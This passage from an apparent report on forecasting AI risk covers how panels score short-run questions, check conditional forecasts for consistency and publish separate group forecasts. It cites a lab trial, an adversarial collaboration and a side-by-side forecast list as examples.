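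| 11. Score the short-run questions, and rerun the panel when important evidence arrives | Inference only | Scores can reveal a bias but can't validate a forecast for 2100 |

Panels should do more than list benchmarks when choosing short-run questions. They should pick questions that divide people who disagree about the long run, and say beforehand how much each answer would change their risk estimate. The laboratory trial is a model for this. Parry and colleagues' respondents said that their median outbreak forecast would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent if a repeat found novices succeeding 25 percent of the time with AI and 5 percent without. They also predicted a success rate of only 7 percent with AI for a 2026 repeat. A repeat would test that prediction and show whether people revise their forecasts as they said they would. Scores for AI capabilities, actual harm and government action should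 stay separate, because the same kinds of forecasters have performed so differently in predicting benchmarks and laboratory results.

A panel can check its conditional forecasts against its overall forecast with one line of arithmetic. If it gives a 20 percent chance that AI gains some ability, a 1.5 percent risk with that ability and a 0.2 percent risk without it, the overall risk should be 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.46 percent. If the panel instead puts the overall risk at 0.3 percent, it has to change at least one of these forecasts, and working out which may teach its members more than another round of forecasting.

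Publishing each group's forecast separately matters because a combined figure can depend more on the formula than on anyone's opinion. The two medians from the adversarial collaboration were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Their ordinary mean is about 10 percent, but averaging the log-odds gives 1.7 percent. On short-run questions, past scores could show which formula works better, but for these long-run questions there are none. A reader who saw only one of these averages would not guess that one group had said 20 percent and the other almost zero. A combined figure can also hide disagreement between people and models, such as the tenfold gap in the ransomware scenario. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models with very different totals may still rank the available safeguards in the same order, and a policymaker can act on that ranking without choosing between the totals. They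 also expect officials to trust human judgment more than a model's, regardless of accuracy, which is another reason to publish the two separately.

One precedent for side-by-side publication is Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which lists expert medians next to forecasts from three AI systems and Metaculus. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, keeps resolved and canceled questions on the list so that the record stays complete. The forecast dates weaken the comparison, because one system forecast on June 16 and the experts had until July 27. Some of the differences may only reflect six weeks of news.
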